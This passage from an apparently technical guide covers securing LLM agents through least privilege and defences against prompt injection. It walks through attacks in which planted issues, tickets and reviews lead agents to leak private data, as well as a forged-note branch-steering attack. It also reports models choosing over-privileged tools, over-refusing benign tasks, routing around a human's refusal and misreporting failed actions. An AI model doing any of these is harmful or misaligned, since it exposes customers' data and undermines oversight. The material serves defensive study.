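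In *Infrastructure Compromise*, Ponte (2026) publishes in full a rejected report on LlamaIndex functions that write files to any path they receive. Ponte scores the flaw at 10.0, which looks too high on the evidence. The report's test script passes a dangerous path straight to the function and replaces the real file operations with stand-ins, so it shows that the function accepted the path, but not how an attacker would get the path into a working application. By Ponte's account, the maintainers replied that setting security boundaries was the user's job, then removed the code a week later in a commit labelled as cleanup. Ponte regards this as a secret fix, though it could also have been routine cleanup. Ponte correctly notes that scanners that look up CVEs won't warn anyone still running the old code.

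The maintainers' argument is convincing when a function is obviously dangerous. A tool for running SQL has to run SQL, and no check inside a pickle loader can make a pickle file from an untrusted source safe. The argument is much weaker for the "lc" flaw. A developer who calls a function to display an agent's progress has no reason to expect it to create objects from the model's reply, and can't easily check data passed between steps inside the framework.

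For the follow-up flaw of May 2026, LangChain's advisory suggests a check that developers can add. The shop can convert each customer's message to plain text before passing it to LangChain, which takes a line or two of code and stops customers from submitting a dictionary instead. An attack can still come through the model's response, and only the framework's own fix prevents that.

### Which versions contain the fixes

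LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex each consist of several packages with their own version numbers, so a system can have a recent version of one package and outdated versions of others. Cyata advises companies to check which version of langchain-core is installed on their live systems.

| Flaw | Package | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664 ("lc" key) | langchain-core | 0.3.81 or 1.2.5 |
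| CVE-2026-34070 (prompt files) | langchain-core | 1.2.22 |
| CVE-2026-44843 (broad loading) | langchain-core | 0.3.85 or 1.3.3 |
| CVE-2025-67644 (SQLite query) | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite | 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022 (Redis query) | langgraph-checkpoint-redis | 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-28277 (MessagePack loading) | langgraph | 1.0.10 |
| CVE-2026-48775 (JSON loading) | langgraph-checkpoint | 4.1.1 |
| CVE-2025-1793 (vector stores) | llama-index and the affected database packages | 0.12.28 for llama-index |
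| CVE-2025-3108 (pickle loading) | llama-index-core | 0.12.41, which changes only the name and the warning |

A shop that last updated langchain-core in December 2025 would have missed two later fixes. Updating alone does not fix CVE-2025-3108. The developer has to search the shop's code for the affected class under both of its names and make sure it never loads data from outside.

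## Privilege scope

An agent's privilege scope is everything its credentials and tools allow it to read, change or send. An attacker who steals a shop's payment key, or takes over its agent by planting instructions in a review, can do only what the key or the agent's tools permit. For example, a thief can't redirect the shop's takings with a key that can only refund past orders, but can if the key can also change the bank account that receives them. The same limits apply to the model's own mistakes.

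OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can reach from its "effective blast radius", the harm still possible with all controls in place. In one example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits the damage from a bad message, but the agent has still read the records and might disclose them some other way.

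### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the name to describe an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

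Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources and couldn't keep them separate. It wrote statistics with the company's authority and debugging output with the user's, but it couldn't specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare's engineers added a way to choose between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

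The shop's agent can be a confused deputy too. If *get_order* uses the shop's authority to fetch any order, a customer who types a stranger's order number can get the stranger's address. To apply Hardy's idea, when a customer logs in, the shop's program would create a reference to that customer's orders and give it directly to the tool. The model could still call the tool with someone else's order number, but the tool wouldn't have access to that order.

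Agents are harder to protect than the compiler because it is often unclear whose instruction they are following. Deciding whether an action is legitimate requires knowing which part of the input led to it, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an ideal that real defences can only approximate. Narrow authority works without that knowledge. For example, an email tool can be restricted to writing only to the address on the order.

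### Three ways to give an agent authority

| Source of authority | What a hijacked agent can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared service account | Everything that any customer or task might need | The database can't tell which agent or customer a request is for |
| The user's own delegated rights | Everything that user has delegated | A user with broad access may pass all of it on |
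| A short-lived token for one task | What the task needs, until the token expires | Someone has to define what each task needs |

A service account belongs to a program and is the quickest option to set up. If several MCP servers log in to a database with the same service account, the database gives them all the same rights (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *MAP*). For example, if a server that writes reports shares an account with a server that maintains the database, and that account is allowed to delete tables, the reporting server can delete them too.

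With delegated rights, an agent working for one customer can't read another's orders. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) explains that in Microsoft 365, delegated permissions let an application act for a signed-in user, while application permissions work without one and may cover a whole organisation. Delegation fails if the software mixes up its users. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier research that found MCP servers commonly reuse a saved authorisation regardless of who is calling.

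OpenAI advises against long-lived or shared credentials. It recommends creating a token for each task, tied to the agent and the person who requested the task, and exchanging it for short-lived credentials that each work for one resource and action. Short lifetimes mainly help against stolen credentials. An agent that has just read a malicious review can misuse a valid token within seconds, so narrow scope matters more in that case. Tokens the agent already has may stay valid after the shop stops it, so the shop has to revoke them separately.

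### What OAuth scopes can express

Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives a token with one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar.

Scopes can grant access to one service but not another, or permission to read but not write. Some permission systems are finer-grained. In Microsoft Teams, for example, someone who owns two teams can give an application access to only one of them.

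Scopes are much less suited to expressing the purpose of an action. A scope for making refunds doesn't normally specify that the refund must be for order 4417, be no more than the item's price and follow a report of damage. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent might have permission to pay the supplier the renewal fee, but nobody has authorised it to renew the contract.

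Scopes can also give an application more data than it uses. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 218 applications for Google, Trello, Slack and GitHub and found that many need only specific information from the data they receive. It proposes putting a program between the service and the application to filter the data first.

A task may have no single smallest set of scopes. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, at least two sets of permissions were sufficient and neither contained the other. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the way the companies group their functions, so real agents may encounter this problem more or less often.

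One of Xu's examples is reading project information from BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One sufficient scope covers 286 operations in 10 services and includes permission to change data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. A company should choose the read-only scope if it mainly fears damage, but probably the narrower one if it mainly fears leaks.

Official risk ratings don't always distinguish broad permissions from narrow ones. Microsoft gives its highest privilege level, 4, to two permissions that both allow the same task, although one grants access to 355 endpoints (addresses where programs request operations) and the other to only 11.

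### Two demonstrations of excessive scope

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) first described the attack in which a public bug report leads an agent to publish private data. The researchers created a GitHub account with a public project and several private ones, then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the public project's open issues, which included a planted one. After reading it, the agent published the names of private projects and the fictional user's salary and plan to move to South America.

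Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow". The GitHub server worked as designed, so patching it couldn't fully solve the problem. The credential was too broad, giving access to every project when the job needed only one. A commenter in the forum thread *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out that GitHub already offered tokens restricted to a single project. Such a token would have prevented this leak, but wouldn't suit a task that involves both a public and a private project.

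GitHub (2025) later began scanning for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public projects. This could catch a leaked key, but probably not personal details such as a salary or someone's plans to move.

The second demonstration, by a team at General Analysis, used the database service Supabase. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack. A developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list recent support tickets from the database. In one ticket, an attacker has written instructions to read a table of secret access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a message. If Cursor follows the instructions, the attacker can open the ticket and read the tokens.

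According to Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, the customer could only create tickets and messages, and the human support worker could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. The agent had far more access than the support worker because it used a special account, *service_role*, that could run any query on any table.

General Analysis reported that this account bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each account may see. Supabase objected in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP doesn't bypass those rules, but accepted that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The distinction matters little to the victim, because the rules don't restrict that account.

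Supabase also stated in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, and acknowledged that this reduced the risk but did not remove it. A read-only connection, which its documentation already recommended, would have stopped the agent from adding the tokens to the ticket, but the agent could still have read them and might have sent them out through another tool. Supabase now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data. Developers of a shop's support agent can't follow that advice, because the agent must answer questions about real orders.

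### How common excessive permissions are

Ma and colleagues measured the problem in public MCP servers for SQL databases. They found 272 such servers among 10,862 in two public collections and could download the code for 254. For each of those 254, they compared the permissions requested in its setup instructions with the database operations visible in its code. They sorted both into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administration, which includes deleting whole tables.

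In 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher privilege level than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers explicitly specified full control of the database, though 31 of those servers had only operations for reading and adding records. Forty-six servers had working database credentials written into their code.

The study measured the permissions that the instructions request, but a careful operator may grant fewer. It may also overstate the excess for servers that run whatever SQL a model writes, because those queries don't appear in the code. But its three permission levels are too coarse to detect every excess, so a server that needs one table but can read the entire database would count as having the right permissions.

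Agents also tend to use more privilege than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but the lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors. Six models used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

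Errors made this much more likely. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool immediately in five tasks, but did so in 13 after one less powerful tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Some of these choices may be reasonable, since a person might also try something different after two failures. But if the shop's agent switches to a general database tool because *get_order* is down, an ordinary fault has given it wider access to customers' data.

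*FORTIS* (2026) found similar behaviour without any attack. Models chose broad tools when a request covered several items, although they could have used a narrow tool repeatedly. They also chose broad tools when the narrow tool lacked an optional feature.

Telling the model how powerful each tool is somewhat reduces unnecessary use of powerful tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated the 544 tasks with eight models and added this information to the tool descriptions. Unnecessary use fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models mainly delayed using the powerful tools until the standard ones had failed, so removing an unnecessary tool is more reliable than asking the model to avoid it.

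### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The GitHub and Supabase agents were dangerous because of what they could do in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft. The last is the hardest to remove completely, because an agent can hide data in the address of an image it loads or a link it shows to the user.

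The trifecta doesn't cover harm that involves no data leak, such as when an agent follows an injected instruction to delete orders or pay false refunds. Willison acknowledged this limitation when reviewing Meta's broader rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025).

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also lists three properties an agent may have: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Under this rule, a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details should ask before booking, and a research assistant that browses freely should do so without the user's logins.

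The rule seems to permit an agent that reads strangers' text and changes things, provided it has no access to anything sensitive. Such an agent can still do harm. If the shop uses an agent to remove abusive reviews, an injected instruction could make it delete every negative review. The rule prevents this only if the developer recognises the review system itself as sensitive, and a developer might not, because the reviews are public.

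Deciding which inputs are trustworthy can be equally hard. A delivery note comes from the shop's own database, but a customer typed it. The single-session limit also leaves a gap, because an instruction saved in the agent's memory can return in a later session that contains no obviously untrusted text.

Supervision may also be weak. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but users who approve almost everything may miss a harmful one. Meta warns that users may confirm requests blindly. It also notes that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or any false statements in its replies, and that it supplements least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a job requires.

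Many useful agents need all three properties. The shop's agent, for example, reads reviews, looks up customers' orders, and sends money and messages. The shop can still reduce how much of each the agent has.

### Reducing the shop agent's rights

Suppose the developer first built the agent with one database account that could read and change everything, and with the shop's main payment key.

| Tool | Rights before | Rights after | What an injected instruction could still do |
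|---|---|---|---|
| *search_reviews* | Read and change the whole database | Read published reviews only | Make the agent give false information about a product |
| *get_order* | Read any customer's order | Read the logged-in customer's orders, without card details | Make the agent misreport an order, or put the customer's address in its reply |
| *issue_refund* | Send any amount to any card, and change the payout account | Refund an eligible item to the card that paid for it | Refund a customer who wanted a replacement |
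| *send_email* | Send any text to any address | Send fixed templates to the address on the order | Send the customer an unwanted message |

The planted review from the kettle example now fails because the agent can't email the order details to the attacker. But the agent's reply in the chat window could still contain a link or an image whose address includes the customer's details. The shop should stop the chat window from loading outside images and showing links that the model wrote.

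The agent still has a weak form of all three of Meta's properties. Its clearest remaining way to change state is to issue a refund, but the tool does so only if staff or the courier have confirmed the problem, which is arguably the kind of independent check Meta asks for.

Where the shop enforces each limit also matters. An attacker who steals the payment key can bypass checks in the code of *issue_refund*, but if the key can only make refunds, the payment service will reject any other use. Similarly, the database should enforce read-only access through the account's permissions.

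These restrictions have drawbacks. Fixed email templates can't answer unusual questions, and customers who order without an account need another way to prove who they are. Permissions can also expand again over time. *MCP-38* (2026) warns that servers request more permissions as they gain features but keep them after those features are removed.

### When agents call other agents

The shop could try to satisfy the Rule of Two by splitting its agent in two. One would read reviews and have no other tools. The other would handle orders, refunds and emails, and never open a review. When a customer asks about cracked kettles, the second agent would request a summary from the first.

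If the planted instruction remains in the summary, it reaches the agent that can act on it. In the opinion piece *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, RK (2026) argues that this arrangement in effect lets an unauthenticated outsider influence the second agent's systems. The first agent has few rights, but anyone who controls its output may also be able to use the second agent's rights. Splitting the work between agents can even make an attack easier. In the email experiment by Chang and colleagues, a team of agents ran malicious code far more often than a single agent using the same model.

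According to *AIP* (2026), which proposes a new identity protocol for agents, OAuth tokens don't record who delegated to whom. An agent also can't narrow its own token's permissions before giving it to another agent. If a second agent requests payment for a customer's kettle, the payment service can check that the agent's token is valid, but not that the request began with the customer.

A shop can reduce the danger by limiting what passes between the agents. If the first agent can return only the number of reviews that mention cracks, it can't pass on an instruction, though an attacker could still inflate the number with false reviews. The shop should also give the second agent only the current customer's access rights, so a request from another agent can't expand them.

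### Who sets the limits

The frameworks leave most of these decisions to developers. LangChain's approval step is optional, and according to Ponte, LlamaIndex's maintainers consider security boundaries the user's responsibility.

OpenAI advises companies to treat every tool they connect as a grant of authority, and to review the tool again when an update adds new actions. It also recommends testing tools in combination, because two tools that are safe separately may together create a way to leak data.

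*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, divides responsibility among five groups. Model developers should anticipate how people will use their models and work on defences against injection. Deployers, such as the shop, should restrict the agent's access, isolate it and monitor what it does. Outside services that agents interact with may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant it, and the possible damage grows with those permissions.

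That last point applies better to someone who connects an assistant to their own email than to the shop's customers, who don't choose the agent's permissions. OpenAI's guide assigns responsibility for the outcome to the organisation that deploys the agent. Model developers stand to benefit from that answer, but only the shop can decide which addresses *send_email* may reach.

The fifth group is companies that provide tools and harnesses, including the makers of LangChain and LlamaIndex. The Forum describes what they supply but lists no specific duties for them, although their default settings determine how much an agent can do without approval unless a developer changes them.

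## Defences around the model and what they cost

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but the shop's agent still has to read strangers' reviews and pay refunds. Developers can add defences between the text and the tools. A filter tries to recognise an attack and remove it before the model reads it. Other defences restrict which tool calls can follow, so they don't need to recognise the attack. Almost all of these defences also stop the agent from completing some legitimate tasks, and that loss often decides whether a defence is usable.

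### Filters and injection detectors

Many filters are small classifiers trained to spot injections. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them (PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector) by scoring each sentence in a tool result and deleting any that looked like an injection. It also tested DataFilter, a language model that reads the user's request and the tool result, then returns the result with any injected instructions removed.

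The researchers used 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 attack cases. They first tried the benchmark's fixed attack, then attacks that a language model revised over six rounds, given only each version's success rate. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that readily follows injected instructions, so the effect of each filter is easy to see.

| Filter | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
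|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |

These figures measure a filter's effect on the agent, not the share of sentences it classifies correctly, but they are still a useful guide to missed attacks and false alarms. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but deleted so much harmless text that the agent failed a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. PromptGuard reduced task completion only slightly, but it stopped few attacks.

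Filters are even less attractive when the model already resists most injections. On GPT-5.4-mini, PIGuard reduced the success rate of adapted attacks from 8.7% to 5.1%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 77.2% to 47.4%.

Filters raise more false alarms when retrieved content contains instructions that the agent ought to follow, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a successor to AgentDojo, has 60 tasks that each include at least one such instruction. Three commercial models completed 52–60% of the tasks without a filter, 10–12% with PIGuard and at most 2% with ProtectAI's detector.

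Better training can't entirely solve this problem, because a legitimate instruction and a malicious one can have the same wording. Siu and colleagues point out that a filter that ignores who wrote the instruction and what the user wanted must block both or allow both.

Many defences that did well on fixed tests have failed against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports such failures in 12 defences, most of which failed against more than 90% of attacks.

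A filter may be more useful to a shop if it runs on new reviews before they enter the search index. A false alarm at that stage takes a minute of a moderator's time instead of ruining a customer's conversation.

### Choosing the actions before reading

A simple defence is to restrict the agent's tools before it reads any retrieved content. A model lists the tools that the request needs, and the program removes the rest, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising attacks. It would block the email triggered by the planted review, but not an injection that only changed the arguments of a permitted tool.

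A stricter version fixes the whole sequence of calls in advance, in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. The agent can make only the calls in that plan, a guarantee that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Retrieved text can supply values to the plan and determine which of its branches runs, but it can't add a step.

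How much a defence reduces the number of tasks an agent completes depends on how predictable the work is. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing a result, so defences that fix the plan appear to reduce completion only slightly on that benchmark. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require such a change, and choosing the tools in advance reduced GPT-4o's completion rate on them from 53.3% to 8.3%.

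DRIFT, a 2025 design, makes a plan but lets a language model approve departures from it, which brings back some dependence on a model's judgement. GPT-4o completed 30.0% of the AgentDyn tasks with DRIFT. Ma and colleagues found that adapting the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini.

A support agent may lose less than these results suggest, because it can make a new plan after each customer message. It would still fail if a single request needed an action that only the retrieved text revealed.

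### A reader with no tools

Even with a fixed plan, a model has to read the reviews to summarise them. In 2023, Willison proposed giving this job to a separate, quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If it obeys a planted instruction, it can only return bad text. A planning model chooses the tool calls and sees only trusted text. The program stores the quarantined model's output under a name, such as "summary", and the planning model refers to the name without seeing the contents.

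This guarantees that a stranger's text never directly reaches the model that chooses the actions, but the text the quarantined model returns may still be false. If the plan is to email the contact named in a document, the quarantined model might return the attacker's address, and the program would send the message there.

### How CaMeL tracks each value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines both designs and adds a check on the values. It works in four steps.

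1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short Python program. It sees the request and the tool descriptions, but no retrieved content.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a summary or a detail from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. If it combines two values, the result keeps the records of both.
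4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a security policy that a developer has written. The policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

The final check covers the gap in the two-model design. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an injection that changes a recipient's address. The call is in the plan, but the interpreter blocks it because of where the address came from.

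The protection depends on the quality of the policy, and someone has to write a policy for each set of tools. The interpreter also has known gaps. For example, suppose a variable starts as "no" and changes to "yes" only if a review contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the interpreter may record "no" as trusted, even though the review determined the value.

Older models completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL. In tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's task completion rate fell from 66.7% to 26.3%, although no attack succeeded. Li and colleagues found that no model completed any task with it on AgentDyn.

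Newer models are better at writing a complete program in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran CaMeL on each agent. GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 78.4% to 38.1%, but GPT-5.5's fell only from 86.6% to 73.2%. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half the tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. The researchers ran CaMeL without security policies, so completion rates would probably be lower in a complete installation.

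GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attack cases in this test without CaMeL. The defence therefore caused a 13-percentage-point drop and prevented no attacks. However, the attacks were fixed, and a model that resists them may still fail against adapted ones.

Using CaMeL on every agent in a group doesn't automatically protect the group. In one experiment, a coordinating agent put a summary of database records into its request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request, including an instruction hidden in the records, as coming from its user, and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing untrusted values separately from the request. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix.

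### The planted review under CaMeL

Suppose the shop runs its agent under CaMeL. A customer gives order number 4417 and asks whether other buyers' kettles have cracked. The planning model writes a program like this:

```
order   = get_order(4417)
reviews = search_reviews(order.product + " cracked")
answer  = reader("Do these reviews report cracks?", reviews)
reply(answer)
```

The search returns the planted review, and the interpreter passes the reviews to the quarantined model, here called *reader*. Even if *reader* follows the planted instructions, it can only return text because it has no email tool. The program contains no call to *send_email*, so the attack stops at the third line.

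If the customer had asked for the answer by email, the program would include that call but take the recipient from the order. The planted review could still make the summary misleading or add a malicious link to it.

A false-data attack can get past the same design. Suppose a dishonest customer forges a damage confirmation in the delivery note and asks for a refund on an intact kettle. If the shop still uses the original, flexible refund tool, the program might be:

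```
order   = get_order(4417)
damaged = reader("Have staff confirmed damage?", order)
if damaged == "yes":
    issue_refund("order 4417", order.price,
                 order.card, "damaged")
```

The quarantined model incorrectly processes the note as a real field and returns "yes". The refund was already in the plan, and the price and card come from the shop's own records, so a policy that checks only the arguments will allow the refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and it doesn't violate control-flow integrity.

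A policy that refuses any refund influenced by text a customer typed would also block legitimate refunds if the order record mixes such text with the shop's own data. The narrower *issue_refund* is a better solution, as it reads the staff's damage mark directly from the database.

CaMeL protects a trusted user from other people's text, but the shop can't fully trust its own customers. If a customer asks for something improper, the planning model may write it into the plan, so the shop still needs limits built into its tools.

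### Rules for each tool call

A policy engine lets the agent plan as it goes, but checks every tool call against a set of rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine whose rules cover the tool's name and arguments. For the kettle question, the rules might allow *get_order* only for order 4417 and *search_reviews* for any search. The engine blocks calls that match no rule and returns an error so that the agent can try something else.

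Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. Because that model could also be fooled, an ordinary logic program compares the new rules with the old ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, but a person must approve any that would allow additional calls.

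Progent therefore guarantees that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval. It doesn't guarantee that the initial rules are right, that the approver will notice a bad change, or that an allowed call is based on true information. A rule that allows a refund for order 4417 will still allow it when the agent is relying on the forged delivery note. Progent also doesn't check the agent's replies for false statements.

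In Progent's own AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it, even though the researchers approved every expansion of the rules automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

ROPE, a 2026 design, checks less by tracking the origin of sensitive arguments, such as a payment recipient. It blocks a call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user. The table compares these designs on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL's AgentDyn result comes from Li and colleagues, and all other results come from Ma and colleagues.

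| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | Adapted AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 43.3% |

Progent appears to block almost no useful work on AgentDojo, but it prevents agents from completing most AgentDyn tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty writing accurate rules for large sets of tools, and to mistakes that accumulate over long tasks until it blocks almost everything useful. A shop with four tools and short conversations is closer to AgentDojo in these respects.

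ROPE has the best balance in the table, but several of its designers also ran the comparison. Its rule also suits some requests poorly. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever account an invoice names, a strict check would block the payment because the recipient has to come from the invoice.

Other runtimes are designed more for control and record-keeping than for proving safety. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that treats each tool call as a proposal, which the host program can allow, refuse or hold for confirmation. The runtime also records events so that someone can reconstruct what happened. Its designers state that it provides no formal safety guarantee.

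### Sandboxes

A policy engine may run in the same program as the agent, in which case an attacker who exploits a flaw in the framework's code could bypass its rules. A sandbox enforces limits through the operating system or on another machine, where such an attacker can't easily change them.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an agent in an isolated compartment of seL4, a small operating system kernel. The compartment connects only to the functions the task needs. The paper's tests include a script that represents an attacker in full control of the agent. Another system, Argus, watches for actions such as starting a program or opening a network connection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injected instruction, however it is worded, has to trigger one of these actions before it can do damage on the machine.

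Sandboxes suit coding agents better than the shop's agent. The operating system can block an unknown program, but a fraudulent refund uses the same permitted connection to the payment service as a legitimate one.

The boundary also has to stay out of the agent's control. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, warned in June 2026 that in some attacks the agent's output redefined the limits of its sandbox. In others, lists of approved commands helped the attacker because they already included everything the attack needed (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

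### Asking a person

Human approval can stop an attack that every other defence misses, but only if the person understands the request and is still paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the agent ran with automatic approval, which some users chose because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear, for example by showing a routine command to run a setup script but not what the script would do.

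The reports come from cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails overall. Interviews suggest another weakness. After one software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, the agent continued with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusal.

Reducing the number of approval prompts should help. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a system that asked only about certain actions averaged 0.75 prompts per AgentDojo task, and the agent completed all 97 tasks. But the approvers were simulated, and the study assumed how quickly they would tire instead of measuring it. The study also found that approval protects only against the effects the system asks about.

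Alternatively, the user can approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example. Approving a whole plan reduces the number of decisions, but it works only if the agent then keeps to the plan.

Some commercial agents instead let a language model approve actions, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that users may have little or no control over its decisions. Like a filter, such a reviewer can fail to recognise a bad action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated reviewers missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission. Reviewers can also be too strict. The models in *Approve What, Exactly?* refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, although placeholder text in the test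 caused most of those refusals.

At the shop, an employee should approve unusual refunds, since a dishonest customer would approve their own. The approval screen should show the order, amount, card and damage record from the shop's database. If it shows the model's explanation instead, a forged delivery note that misleads the model could mislead the employee too.

### What developers have to build

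LangChain provides approval middleware, but developers have to add it themselves. Shi and colleagues also wrote Progent as LangChain middleware, so developers can add it without rewriting the agent. In their tests, attacks on agents using Progent succeeded about 1% of the time.

LangGraph lets developers write a fixed plan themselves. The shop could define a path for product questions that runs the search, sends the reviews to a model without tools and returns the answer. No edge in that path would lead to a refund or an email. The developer has to create this separation, because LangGraph will also run a graph in which one model reads the reviews and has every tool.

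Developers who use LlamaIndex will probably also have to supply these checks themselves. In either framework, a CaMeL-style design needs an interpreter that tracks values, a policy for the shop's tools, and a description of what each tool returns. The planning model needs these descriptions because it has to write code for results it will never see. Ordinary tool definitions often omit them, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add one to every tool before their agents could do useful work.

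## How errors arise and spread in multi-step workflows

An agent can refund the wrong order or lose a customer's request even when nobody is attacking it. The cause may be as ordinary as a slow payment service or a search that returns nothing. A single fault often does little harm, but in a workflow with many steps, the agent may base later steps on the resulting error before anyone notices.

### Where a step can fail

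| Fault | Example at the shop | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | The model leaves out the order number | An error from the tool |
| Wrong but valid argument | The model looks up order 4471 instead of 4417 | Nothing, if the same customer placed both orders |
| Timeout | The payment service takes too long to answer | An error, which doesn't show whether the money moved |
| Rate limit | The model's provider rejects requests during a busy sale | An error that usually goes away after a wait |
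| Empty result read as fact | The review search breaks and returns an empty list, so the model reports that nobody has complained | The search tool's own logs |
| Error explained away | A refund fails, but the model tells the customer the money is on its way | The payment records |
| Lost context | The program shortens a long conversation and drops the customer's request for a replacement | A complaint from the customer |
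| Loop | The model repeats a failing search in slightly different words | A step limit or a large bill |

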